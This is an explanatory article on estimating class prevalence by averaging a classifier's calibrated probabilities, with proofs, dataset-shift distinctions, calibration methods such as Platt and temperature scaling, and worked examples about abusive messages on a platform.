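# Estimating prevalence by averaging a classifier's probabilities: why calibration makes it work and how it fails

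## Measuring how common something is with a classifier

Quantification, or prevalence estimation, is the task of estimating the prevalence of a class, meaning the share of a collection that belongs to it, when most or all of the collection is unlabelled. Epidemiologists want to know the prevalence of a disease in a population, ecologists that of a coral species on a reef, and political scientists that of favourable posts about a candidate. People can rarely inspect every item in such collections, so researchers train a classifier on labelled items, run it on the unlabelled ones, and turn its outputs into a single percentage. One of the simplest ways to do this is to average the probabilities of belonging to the class that the classifier assigns to the items.

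Suppose the staff of a messaging platform want to know what share of this month's 100,000 messages is abusive. Last year they read 2,000 messages and marked each one abusive or civil, but nobody has read this month's. Wu and Resnick (2024) worked on a very similar problem in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. They estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news topics on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube during 2022, with human labels only for comments from August 2021. They ran every comment through Perspective API, a ready-made toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, and estimated 12.93% for YouTube, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 7.75% for Reddit. Different estimation techniques produced a range of answers for each platform and week from the same classifier outputs.

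When the goal is to measure how common something is, the individual items hardly matter. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two surveys. A phone company that asks customers how satisfied they are needs to know which customers may leave, so it can call them with a better offer. A researcher who asks people what they think of onions in cheeseburgers only needs to know how many people like the onions.

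### Why good labels can add up to a bad total

The obvious method is to have the classifier label each item and then count the positives. Even a good classifier can give a wrong count this way, because false positives (civil messages labelled abusive) raise the count and false negatives (abusive messages labelled civil) lower it. The error in the total is the difference between the two. Esuli and colleagues compare a classifier that makes 10 errors of each kind with one that makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The second is better by F1, a standard measure of accuracy on the positive class, but its count is two too low, while the first classifier's count is exactly right.

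Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, called it ill-conceived to tune a classifier until its false positives and false negatives cancel, because the balance depends on the prevalence one is trying to find. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones. If a third of the messages are abusive, false negatives and false positives each make up 3.3% of the collection, so the count is exact. But if only 5,000 of 100,000 messages are abusive, the classifier catches 4,500 of them and wrongly flags 4,750 of the 95,000 civil ones, for a total of 9,250. The estimated prevalence is nearly double the true one, even though almost 95% of the individual labels are correct.

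Forman found the same pattern in practice. He trained a text classifier on 100 positives and 100 negatives, and it reached an F1 of nearly 90% in cross-validation, but its counts were consistently off whenever the test collection wasn't evenly split. Esuli and colleagues ran a larger experiment with film reviews. They trained nine classifiers on sets of 5,000 reviews that ranged from 10% to 90% positive, then used them to count positives in test sets that ranged from 0% to 100% positive. The estimates always fell between the true prevalence and the training prevalence, and were very often much closer to the training prevalence.

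A learning algorithm that maximises accuracy on data with few positives will favour the negative class, so the count of positives tends to be too low. In an experiment that Esuli and colleagues cite, with 5,148 test sets, the average ratio of false negatives to false positives for the majority class was 0.109. An exact count needs a ratio of 1. Abuse is usually rare, so the platform's staff should not expect the classifier's errors to cancel.

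### Counting labels and averaging scores

We want to estimate the prevalence of the positive class among the items x₁, …, xₙ. Many classifiers first compute a score s(x), their estimate of the probability that x is positive. They then assign a label h(x), which is 1 (positive) if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, and 0 (negative) otherwise. The scores and the labels each give a simple estimate of prevalence.

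Classify-and-count (CC) is the share of items that the classifier labels positive:

CC = [h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)] / n

Probabilistic classify-and-count (PCC) is the average score:

PCC = [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)] / n

The two can differ a lot. For example, if 900 of 1,000 messages score 0.1 and the other 100 score 0.8, CC with a threshold of 0.5 gives 10%, while PCC gives (90 + 80) / 1,000, or 17%. If one in ten of the low-scoring messages and eight in ten of the high-scoring ones are abusive, 17% is correct. CC's estimate is too low because the threshold turns every 0.1 into a 0, which misses the 90 abusive messages among the low scorers.

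Averaging depends on the scores being calibrated. Wu and Resnick warn that neither counting items above a threshold nor summing raw scores gives very good estimates. A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a meaningful probability, and deep neural networks especially tend to produce overconfident scores. The classifier may also have been trained on a different kind of data from the data being measured. Jigsaw trained Perspective API on comments from places such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and researchers then applied it to Reddit and YouTube.

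### Scores, true posteriors and calibration

The source distribution supplied the labelled data (last year's messages), and the target distribution is the one whose prevalence we want to estimate (this month's messages). Under either distribution, the true posterior is the actual probability that an item with input x is positive. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even for a fixed text. For example, "Nice one, genius" is an insult in some threads and banter in others, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two. Annotators also disagree. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, therefore treat each human label as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the text, and aim to estimate the average of those probabilities over the target.

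The score is the classifier's stand-in for the true posterior. It need not match it on every input to be useful, and the weaker property that matters most for PCC is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she forecast a 60% chance of rain, on 20% of the days for which she forecast 20%, and so on. In symbols, a classifier is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = v for every score v that occurs,

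where X is the input of a randomly drawn item and Y is its label, 1 for positive. The idea came out of meteorology in the early 1970s, according to Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, who also proves that the average score of a classifier calibrated on a collection equals the prevalence there.

Calibration and accuracy are different properties. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Card and Smith point out that a classifier that gives every item a score equal to the share of positives in the labelled data is likewise calibrated on those data, but its scores can't distinguish any two items. A classifier can also be fairly accurate but badly overconfident, for example if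 its scores are all 0.99 or 0.01 and only 90% of the labels it assigns are right.

Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the distribution of the data. If the 30% forecaster moved to a town where it rains one day in ten and kept making the same forecasts, they would no longer be calibrated. Similarly, 60% of last year's messages with a score of 0.6 may have been abusive, compared with 40% of this month's. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated both for the training set and for a collection with different class proportions.

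A classifier's calibration error is the average absolute gap between its scores and the observed share of positives at each score. Its mean bias is its average score minus the true prevalence, which equals the error of PCC over a whole population. A classifier can have calibration error but no mean bias. For example, if its scores are 0.1 too high for half the items and 0.1 too low for the other half, the calibration error is 0.1 and the mean bias is zero.

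### Three kinds of shift

People measure prevalence because they suspect that something has changed between the source and the target. If the two had the same distribution, last year's prevalence would serve for this month, and there would be little to estimate. Which methods still work depends on what has changed. The table follows the usual definitions, as given in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026). P(Y) is the class proportions, and P(X) is the mix of inputs.

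| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Class proportions, P(Y) | Inputs within each class, P(X given Y) | A feud doubles the share of abuse, but abusive messages read as they did before, and so do civil ones |
| Covariate shift | Mix of inputs, P(X) | True posterior for each input, P(Y given X) | More messages are about elections and fewer about cooking, but readers would judge any given message as before |
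| Concept shift | True posterior, P(Y given X) | Mix of inputs, P(X) | New rules count as abusive some messages that the old ones allowed |

Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change, among other names. Prevalence can change in every row of the table. For example, if messages about elections are more often abusive than messages about cooking, a month with more election messages has more abuse because of covariate shift. González and colleagues therefore stress that a change in class proportions is not enough to establish label shift, which also requires the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same.

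The rows can overlap. When no input can belong to both classes, the true posterior is always 0 or 1, so a change in class proportions alone doesn't affect it and counts as both label shift and covariate shift. Much of the text in abuse detection is ambiguous, so the same change does alter the posterior and counts only as label shift. Concept shift is the hardest of the three because a change in the rules can't be detected from the old labels and the new inputs. González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed for it and expected that any remedy would need new labels.

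### Intrinsic and extrinsic labels

Unlabelled target data can show that the mix of inputs has changed, but rarely why. Card and Smith suggest asking how the labels are produced.

An intrinsic label precedes the text and helps to shape it. Authorship is an example, because different authors favour different words. If one author's share of the documents grows while everyone keeps writing in the same style, the result is label shift. An extrinsic label is a reader's response to an existing text, such as an annotator's judgement that a message is abusive. If annotators respond only to the text, a given message has the same chance of being judged abusive from one year to the next. Any change in prevalence must then come from a change in the messages, which is covariate shift. Wu and Resnick find both kinds of label in product reviews. Whether the buyer recommends the product is intrinsic, because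 the buyer has an opinion before writing the review. Whether other shoppers find the review helpful is extrinsic.

Card and Smith argue that most annotation projects in the social sciences produce extrinsic labels, but that almost all earlier work on estimating proportions assumed label shift. The political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King defended that assumption, arguing that bloggers decide what sentiment they want to convey before writing a post, which would make sentiment intrinsic.

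Abuse can be treated as either intrinsic or extrinsic. The sender may have intended to hurt someone before writing the message, and that intention is intrinsic. But the platform's staff recorded their own judgments as readers, and if they want to estimate the share of messages that such readers would call abusive, the extrinsic account fits better. That account still depends on readers applying the same standards from one year to the next. Esuli and colleagues doubt that one can always classify a problem this way. They compare the question to the chicken and the egg, and add that several kinds of shift may occur together.

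### Where the method came from

Esuli and colleagues trace the idea of averaging probabilities to David Lewis. He remarked in 1995 that anyone who wants to count the members of a class, and has estimates of the probability of membership, should use those estimates directly instead of classifying first. The remark went largely unnoticed. Ten years later, Forman defined the estimation of totals as a separate problem and named it quantification. He considered summing the probabilities but listed it among "non-solutions" because, he argued, calibrated probabilities become uncalibrated as soon as the class distribution changes. He preferred other methods, including an adjusted count, which corrects classify and count (CC) using the classifier's estimated error rates.

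Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010), in *Quantification via Probability Estimators*, objected that earlier work had discarded the probabilities without a deep analysis. They proposed averaging them, with a very simple scaling, and reported that this performed reasonably well. Esuli and colleagues still call Forman's criticism well taken, but it applies more narrowly than it seems to. Forman considered only changes in the relative numbers of positives and negatives, and excluded changes in the character of a class, so his argument is about label shift. Under covariate shift, the true posterior for each input stays the same, and a classifier whose scores come close to it on the target's inputs can still give a good average. Card and Smith based their case for PCC with extrinsic labels on this.

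## Why averaging calibrated probabilities gives the right proportion

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 of this month's messages only three different scores: 600 messages score 0.1, 300 score 0.4 and 100 score 0.9. If the scores are calibrated on these messages, 60 of the 600 are abusive, along with 120 of the 300 and 90 of the 100. That makes 270 abusive messages, or 27%. PCC gives the same answer, because it adds up the same three numbers:

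PCC = (600 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.9) / 1,000 = (60 + 120 + 90) / 1,000 = 27%

CC with a threshold of 0.5 estimates a prevalence of 10%, because only the 100 top-scoring messages exceed it. The table shows where the other positives are.

| Score | Messages | Abusive | Labelled abusive | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 0 | −120 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 100 | +10 |
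| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 100 | −170 |

Most of the missing positives score 0.4. Each of these messages is more likely to be civil than abusive, so "civil" is the best label for it, but 120 of the 300 messages labeled this way are abusive. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the count to 400, or 40%, and no threshold gives 27%.

### The proof for a finite collection

Moreo's proof that the average is right for every calibrated classifier uses the same grouping as the table. Take a collection of n items. For each score v that occurs, let nᵥ be the number of items with that score and mᵥ the number of positives among them. The classifier is calibrated on this collection if mᵥ / nᵥ = v for every v, which is the same as v × nᵥ = mᵥ. Then:

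sum of all scores = sum over v of (v × nᵥ), by grouping the items with equal scores

= sum over v of mᵥ, **because the scores are calibrated on this collection**

= total number of positives, because every item belongs to exactly one group

Dividing by n turns the sum of the scores into PCC and the number of positives into the prevalence, so the two are equal.

Real collections rarely meet this condition exactly. Even if messages that score 0.1 are abusive 10% of the time in the long run, a particular 600 of them may include 55 or 66 abusive ones instead of 60. Moreo notes that some classifiers may give every item a different score. Each group then contains a single item, and its share of positives is 0 or 1, so the scores are calibrated on the collection only if every score is 0 or 1 and correct. For a classifier like this, calibration is more useful as a statement about the population the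 items come from.

### The proof for a population

Let X and Y be the input and label of an item drawn at random from the target, and let E stand for the average over such draws. Then:

E[s(X)] = E[P(Y = 1 | s(X))], **because the scores are calibrated on the target**

= P(Y = 1), by the law of total expectation

When items are grouped by score, the overall share of positives is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by group size. This follows from the law of total expectation and holds for any scores, calibrated or not. Calibration matters only in the step that replaces the score s(X) with the share of positives at that score. The average is over target items, so the score must equal the share of positives among target items with that score.

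Calibration on the source data does not guarantee a correct estimate. Suppose 40% of the messages that scored 0.4 last year were abusive, but only 20% of those that score 0.4 this month are. PCC still adds 120 abusive messages for that group when there are only 60, so it estimates a prevalence of 27% when the true figure is 21%. The error can't be detected from the unlabelled messages alone, because their scores are the same in both cases.

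Covariate shift is the main case in which a classifier trained on the source can stay calibrated on the target, provided that its scores equal the source's true posteriors. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls estimation in this case straightforward in theory but warns that it may not work well in practice, where the posterior is an estimate.

### From prevalence back to calibration

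Moreo also proves the converse. Anyone with a perfect prevalence estimator, one that returns the exact share of positives in any set of items, could use it to build a perfectly calibrated classifier.

The construction starts with any classifier, however badly calibrated. For each raw score, the perfect estimator finds the prevalence among the items that share it, and that prevalence becomes their new score. Suppose the raw scores are 0.3 for 400 messages, 0.5 for 200, 0.6 for 300 and 0.95 for 100, and the estimator returns 10%, 10%, 40% and 90%. The new scores are then 0.1 for 600 messages, 0.4 for 300 and 0.9 for 100, as in the example above. The groups with raw scores of 0.3 and 0.5 have merged, but their new score still matches their prevalence, because combining two groups that are each 10% positive gives a larger group that is also 10% positive.

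This construction needs the right prevalence for each group of messages with the same score, not just for the whole collection. If the platform's staff learned that exactly 27% of the messages were abusive, they could raise or lower all the scores until the average was 27%, but they still wouldn't know whether 40% of the messages that score 0.4 are abusive.

Moreo shows that predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data is equivalent to both calibration and prevalence estimation. Calibrated scores give the expected number of correct labels. In the running example, 90 of the 100 messages labelled abusive are abusive, and 540 + 180 = 720 of the 900 labelled civil are civil, so the accuracy is 81%. Accuracy can also be used to find prevalence. Suppose someone knows only that the labels are 90% accurate among the messages labelled abusive and 80% accurate among those labelled civil. The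 abusive messages are those correctly labelled abusive plus those wrongly labelled civil, so the prevalence is 0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27%. One can therefore build a perfect prevalence estimator from a perfect accuracy predictor, and a perfectly calibrated classifier from that estimator.

These equivalences mean that calibrating scores on an unlabelled target is, in general, as hard as estimating its prevalence. Neither is possible without an assumption about what has changed. For example, a change in the readers' rules would alter the prevalence without changing the old labels or the new messages. The proof that PCC works doesn't remove this difficulty, but it replaces the question of what the prevalence is with the question of whether each score still corresponds to the same proportion of positives as it did on the source. People often know something that helps answer the second question,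 such as how the labels were produced.

### How far the true count can be from the estimate

Even with calibrated scores, the number of abusive messages among a particular 1,000 will usually not be exactly 270. A message that scores s is abusive with probability s, so its label is 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s. The variance of such a label, meaning its average squared distance from s, is

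s × (1 − s)² + (1 − s) × s² = s(1 − s)

If the labels are independent of one another once the scores are known, their variances add up. The standard deviation of the number of positives, which measures its typical distance from the sum of the scores, is therefore

√[s(x₁)(1 − s(x₁)) + … + s(xₙ)(1 − s(xₙ))]

In the running example, the 600 messages that score 0.1 contribute 600 × 0.09 = 54 to the sum, the 300 that score 0.4 contribute 300 × 0.24 = 72, and the 100 that score 0.9 contribute 100 × 0.09 = 9. The total is 135, so the standard deviation is √135, or about 11.6 messages (1.2 percentage points). About 95% of the time, the true count will be within two standard deviations of 270, between about 247 and 293.

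The middle group has less than a third of the messages but contributes more than half of the variance, because s(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

For all 100,000 messages with the same mix of scores, the sum is 13,500 and the standard deviation is 116 messages, or 0.12 points. Chance errors in individual messages mostly cancel in a collection this large, but miscalibration doesn't cancel in the same way. If the scores are one point too high on average, PCC overcounts by 1,000 messages, more than eight times the standard deviation, and collecting more messages won't help. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the uncertainty, and a narrow range around a PCC estimate from a large collection doesn't show that the estimate is accurate unless someone has checked the calibration.

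Independence can also fail, because one insult in a thread tends to provoke another and the same message may appear many times. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 messages came in 500 pairs, and both messages in each pair had the same score and label. The variance would double to 270, and the standard deviation would rise to 16.4 messages.

The formula applies to the share of positives among the items the classifier scored. If the 1,000 messages are a random sample and the staff want the prevalence in the whole month, the relevant error is the difference between the sample's average score and the month's. With the scores in the example, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, again assuming calibration.

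### What a more accurate classifier adds

Neither proof requires the classifier to be accurate, so even a weak classifier gives an unbiased estimate if it is calibrated. The table compares three classifiers calibrated on the same 1,000 messages. One gives every message the same score, one is the classifier from the running example, and one is always right.

| Classifier | Scores | PCC | CC | Correct labels | Standard deviation of the true count |
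|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.27 for all 1,000 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 14.0 messages |
| Running example | 0.1 for 600, 0.4 for 300, 0.9 for 100 | 27% | 10% | 81% | 11.6 messages |
| Perfect | 0 for 730, 1 for 270 | 27% | 27% | 100% | 0 messages |

The PCC estimate is the same in every row, while the CC estimate ranges from 0% to 27%. A better classifier narrows the spread only a little, from 14.0 messages when the classifier can't tell messages apart to 11.6 when it is 81% accurate.

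The standard deviations are closely related to the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probabilities that averages the squared difference between the score and the label. Card and Smith draw on earlier work showing that measures of this kind split into a calibration part and a refinement part, and the refinement part reflects how close the scores are to 0 or 1. For a calibrated classifier, the calibration part is zero and the expected Brier score is the average of s(1 − s), which is 0.197 for the constant classifier, 0.135 for the one in the running example and 0 for the perfect one. Multiplying these values by 1,000 and taking the square root gives the last column of the table.

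Refinement without calibration can make the estimate worse. Suppose an overconfident version of the running example's classifier gives a score of 1 to the 100 messages above the threshold and 0 to the other 900. Its labels don't change, so 81% are still correct, but the PCC estimate falls from 27% to 10% because averaging the scores now only counts the positive labels.

The constant classifier's estimate will stay at 27% even if the prevalence rises to 40% next month. Scores that reflect differences between messages can at least respond when the messages change. Wu and Resnick conclude that a weak classifier can still yield correct prevalence estimates, but they are less certain and less robust to wrong assumptions about what stays the same between the source and the target. For large collections, the estimate's spread is tiny anyway, so robustness is the better reason to want an accurate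 classifier.

### Calibration is sufficient but not necessary

PCC needs only a mean bias of zero, which miscalibrated scores can also have. Suppose the scores in the running example stay the same, but 20% of the messages scoring 0.1 and 20% of those scoring 0.4 are abusive. PCC then counts 60 too few abusive messages in the low group and 60 too many in the middle group. These errors cancel, so the total is still 270 and the estimate of 27% is correct, even though the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12.

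Other fields have their own names for this distinction. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), put "mean calibration", or calibration-in-the-large, at the bottom of a hierarchy of definitions for medical risk models. It requires only that the average predicted risk match the observed event rate. *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) calls calibrated predictions "unbiased in the small" and predictions that are right on average "unbiased in the large".

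The calibration error still limits how wrong PCC can be. Write c(v) for the share of positives among target items that score v. By the law of total expectation, P(Y = 1) is the average of c(s(X)), so

mean bias = E[s(X)] − P(Y = 1) = E[s(X) − c(s(X))]

calibration error = E[ |s(X) − c(s(X))| ]

The mean bias and the calibration error average the same gaps, but positive and negative gaps can cancel only in the mean bias. The size of the mean bias is therefore at most the calibration error. If a classifier's calibration error on the target is 0.03, PCC is off by at most three percentage points in the population. The size of the mean bias equals the calibration error when all the gaps have the same sign. If the shares of abusive messages at the three scores were 5%, 30% and 80%, every score would be too high, and the calibration error and the mean bias would both be 0.07.

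Popordanoska, Bertels and colleagues proved this bound for medical scans in *On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation* (2021). A neural network gives each voxel, a small cube of the scan, a probability of belonging to a tumour or a stroke lesion. The sum of these probabilities estimates the volume, so this is PCC with voxels in place of messages. They tested 18 combinations of training loss and calibration method on two datasets, one of 285 brain tumour scans and one of 94 stroke scans. The correlation between a model's average calibration error and the average size of its bias was 0.91 for strokes but only 0.30 for tumours. Calibration error can therefore be a good or a rather poor guide to which model will give the best totals, depending on how much the gaps cancel.

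There is no bound in the other direction, and Popordanoska and colleagues give an example in which averaging two classifiers destroys calibration but keeps the total right. The example has 100 positives and 200 negatives. Classifiers A and B both give 50 of the negatives a score of 0 and the other 150 a score of 0.25. Classifier A gives half of the positives a score of 1 and the other half 0.25, and classifier B swaps the two halves. Both are calibrated, since 50 of the 200 items that score 0.25 are positive. When the two classifiers' scores are averaged for each item, every positive gets 0.625 and no negative gets more than 0.25. The average score is still one third, the true prevalence, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the classes perfectly. But all of the items that score 0.625 are positive and none of those that score 0.25 are, so the calibration error has gone from zero to 0.25. Averaging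 several calibrated classifiers to get better scores can therefore make the scores of individual items miscalibrated without damaging PCC.

The calibration error can also greatly overstate the risk of error in the total. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one negative and one positive. If both score 0.5, the classifier is perfectly calibrated. If the negative scores 0.499 and the positive 0.501, they fall into separate groups, and the calibration error jumps from zero to 0.499. The average score and the prevalence are both 0.5 in either case.

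Błasiok and colleagues instead propose measuring the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them calibrated. In the example this distance is at most 0.001, because an average change of that size returns both scores to 0.5. The distance is never greater than the calibration error. It also bounds the mean bias, because the nearest calibrated classifier's average score equals the prevalence, and the original classifier's average score can differ from that by no more than the average change in the scores. However, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) says the distance is challenging to measure because it depends on the inputs as well as on the scores and labels.

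Zero mean bias is enough for PCC to be right, but miscalibrated scores have zero mean bias only for some mixes of scores. In the earlier example, the classifier's errors of 60 messages cancelled. If next month 300 messages score 0.1, 600 score 0.4 and 100 score 0.9, with the same share of abusive messages at each score as this month, the true prevalence is still 27%, but PCC gives 36%, because the group with scores that are too high has doubled and the group with scores that are too low has halved. If the scores had been calibrated in each group and had remained so, PCC would have been right for both months. Relying on miscalibrated scores to average out is much like tuning a classifier until its false positives and false negatives cancel, which Forman warned against for CC.

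Calibration on a whole collection doesn't guarantee the right answer for its parts. Suppose half of the 300 messages that score 0.4 come from a gaming forum, where 60% of them are abusive, and half from a cooking forum, where 20% are. Overall, 40% are abusive, so PCC gets the total right. But it estimates 60 abusive messages in each forum, when among these messages the gaming forum has 90 and the cooking forum has 30. Popordanoska and colleagues found errors of this kind in individual scans, where all of their models tended to underestimate large tumours and lesions and overestimate small ones. Such errors matter because many applied questions are about differences between groups, as *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out. To compare the two forums, the platform's staff would need scores that are calibrated, or at least right on average, within each forum.

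## Getting calibrated probabilities and checking them

Many classifiers are not calibrated after training. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, describes some typical patterns. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, tends to push scores towards 0 and 1 when the features carry overlapping information. Random forests, which average many decision trees, rarely give scores near 0 or 1, because a score of exactly 0 or 1 requires every tree to agree. The usual remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a calibration map, a function that turns each raw score into a probability.

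### Splitting the labelled data

Fitting a calibration map means comparing raw scores with labels, using items the classifier should not have trained on. A classifier usually does better on its training data than on new data, so a map fitted to its training scores would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

The map also fits some of the noise in its own calibration data, so checking it requires a third dataset. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), the recalibration method guaranteed that all six regression models were perfectly calibrated on the data used to recalibrate them. On new data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the model was calibrated for three of the six.

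The platform's staff could randomly divide last year's 2,000 labelled messages into 1,000 for training, 500 for fitting the map and 500 for checking it. Copies of the same message should go into the same set, or the check will make the probabilities look better calibrated than they are. If 1,000 messages are too few to train on, cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The staff would set aside 500 messages for the check and divide the other 1,500 into five parts. They would train on four parts, score the fifth, and repeat until all 1,500 messages each had a score from a classifier that was not trained on that message. They could then fit one map to all the scores.

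All of these messages are from last year, so even a perfect result only shows that the scores are calibrated on the source.

### Four calibration maps

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

Here f is the raw score and p is the calibrated probability. A sets how steep the curve is, and B shifts it. The best A and B minimize log loss, a penalty that grows quickly as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The method assumes that a curve of this shape can correct the scores. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are not probabilities.

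If the raw score s is already a probability, it is better to convert it to log-odds first, using f = ln(s / (1 − s)). The map can then leave good scores unchanged by setting A = −1 and B = 0. No choice of A and B does this when f is the probability itself. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments. Platt scaling on log-odds was among the three best methods for two-class problems, while applying it directly to probabilities made the scores of classical models worse.

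**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A score of exactly 0.5 never changes. The method assumes that the only problem with the scores is that they are too extreme or not extreme enough.

**Binning** sorts the calibration items into bins with similar scores and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's share of positives. It assumes that items in the same bin have roughly the same probability of being positive.

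**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared distance from the labels. Suppose three groups of 100 messages each have raw scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and contain 12, 8 and 50 abusive messages. The second group has a higher score than the first but fewer abusive messages, so the method merges the two and gives all 200 messages a probability of 20/200, or 0.1. The third group gets 0.5. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) recommends the method for insurance prices, where calibration means that no price group systematically subsidises another, and notes that it has no settings to tune.

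### Which maps get the average right

Binning and isotonic regression both divide the calibration items into groups and give each item a new score equal to the fraction of positives in its group. The new scores are therefore perfectly calibrated on the calibration data, and their average over that data equals the observed prevalence.

Platt scaling has the same property for a different reason. At the best value of B, a small shift of the curve in either direction can't reduce the log loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to B is zero. That derivative is, up to its sign, the sum of the differences between scores and labels, so

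(p₁ − y₁) + (p₂ − y₂) + … + (pₙ − yₙ) = 0

where yᵢ is the label of item i. scikit-learn calls this the balance property and notes that ordinary logistic regression has it too when fitted without a penalty on large weights.

Many implementations follow Platt in softening the labels to avoid overfitting, which changes the average. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the softened labels as (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and 1 / (N₋ + 2) instead of 0. With 50 positives and 450 negatives, the calibrated scores add up to 50.03, a negligible error. With 2 positives and 498 negatives, they add up to 2.5 instead of 2, so the average is 25% too high.

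Temperature scaling has no B, so at the best temperature the differences add up to zero only after each is multiplied by the item's log-odds. Their plain sum needn't be zero. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration messages score 0.2, of which 80 are abusive, and the other 200 score 0.8, of which 100 are abusive. The prevalence is 18%, but the average score is 32%. Whatever the temperature, the two new scores stay equally far from 0.5. The log loss is lowest when the upper score equals the share of messages that the classifier labels correctly, which is (720 + 100) / 1,000, or 0.82. The new scores are then 0.18 and 0.82, which still average 30.8% across the 1,000 messages. Platt scaling gives 0.1 and 0.5 (ignoring the softened labels), which average 18%.

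Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found this problem in neural networks that sort photographs into ten classes (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019). They compared the average predicted probability of each class with its true proportion in new photographs from the same distribution. The mismatch was significantly larger with temperature scaling than with versions that add a shift for each class. With two classes, temperature scaling plus such a shift is Platt scaling.

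Temperature scaling is often recommended for neural networks, but it is a poor default for PCC. It can also fail on other models. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested calibration on models that predict which customers will leave a phone company. The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, and temperature scaling failed to correct the resulting scores, which bunched at two extremes. Extra weight on a class also raises all of its scores, and correcting that requires a shift, which temperature scaling cannot make.

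### Choosing a map

| Map | What it assumes | Average score on the calibration data | With a small calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | An S-shaped curve corrects the scores | Equals the observed prevalence, or nearly so with softened labels | Usually the best choice |
| Temperature scaling | Scores are only too extreme or not extreme enough | Can differ from the observed prevalence | Stable, but can't correct a shift |
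| Isotonic regression | A higher score never means a lower probability | Equals the observed prevalence | Prone to overfitting |
| Binning | Items in a bin have similar probabilities | Equals the observed prevalence | Needs a few wide bins |

According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 calibration items. Later evidence is mixed. In the phone company data, isotonic regression was best for four of the five models. Platt scaling did well on the worst-calibrated models but slightly worsened one that was already well calibrated. Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps generally beat binning and plain isotonic regression. However, they ranked maps by the Brier score, which penalises a map for giving the same score to items that differ. This matters less for PCC, which depends more on the average probability than on differences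 between individual items.

Even Platt scaling's two parameters can be too many to fit when positives are scarce. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) applied Platt scaling separately to 14 diagnostic classes in a study of cold-related disorders. The scaling reduced the calibration error for all three classes with at least 50 cases (from 0.140 to 0.004 in the largest class), but increased it for 10 of the 11 smaller classes.

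With 500 calibration messages, the platform's staff should probably use Platt scaling on log-odds. If only 5% of those messages are abusive, though, the fitted calibration map will depend on about 25 positives.

### Checking the scores

The first check on the third set is the signed average, which is the average score minus the share of positives. It estimates the mean bias, and therefore the error of PCC. If the average score on the 500 check messages is 27.4% and 124 of them (24.8%) are abusive, the estimated bias is +2.6 percentage points.

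Some of the 2.6-point gap may be chance. The standard error of the signed average is roughly the square root of the Brier score divided by the number of items. With the running example's Brier score of 0.135, that is √(0.135 / 500), or 1.6 points, so the gap is within two standard errors of zero. A check of this size can reliably detect only biases larger than about three points.

The next step is to check calibration across the whole range of scores with a reliability diagram, which groups the check items into bins by score and plots each bin's share of positives against its average score. Scores are calibrated in bins on the diagonal and too high in bins below it. A histogram under the diagram shows how many items each bin holds, which matters because a large gap in a nearly empty bin barely affects the overall average.

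The binned calibration error, usually called the expected calibration error or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n items, then

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |share of positives in b − average score in b|

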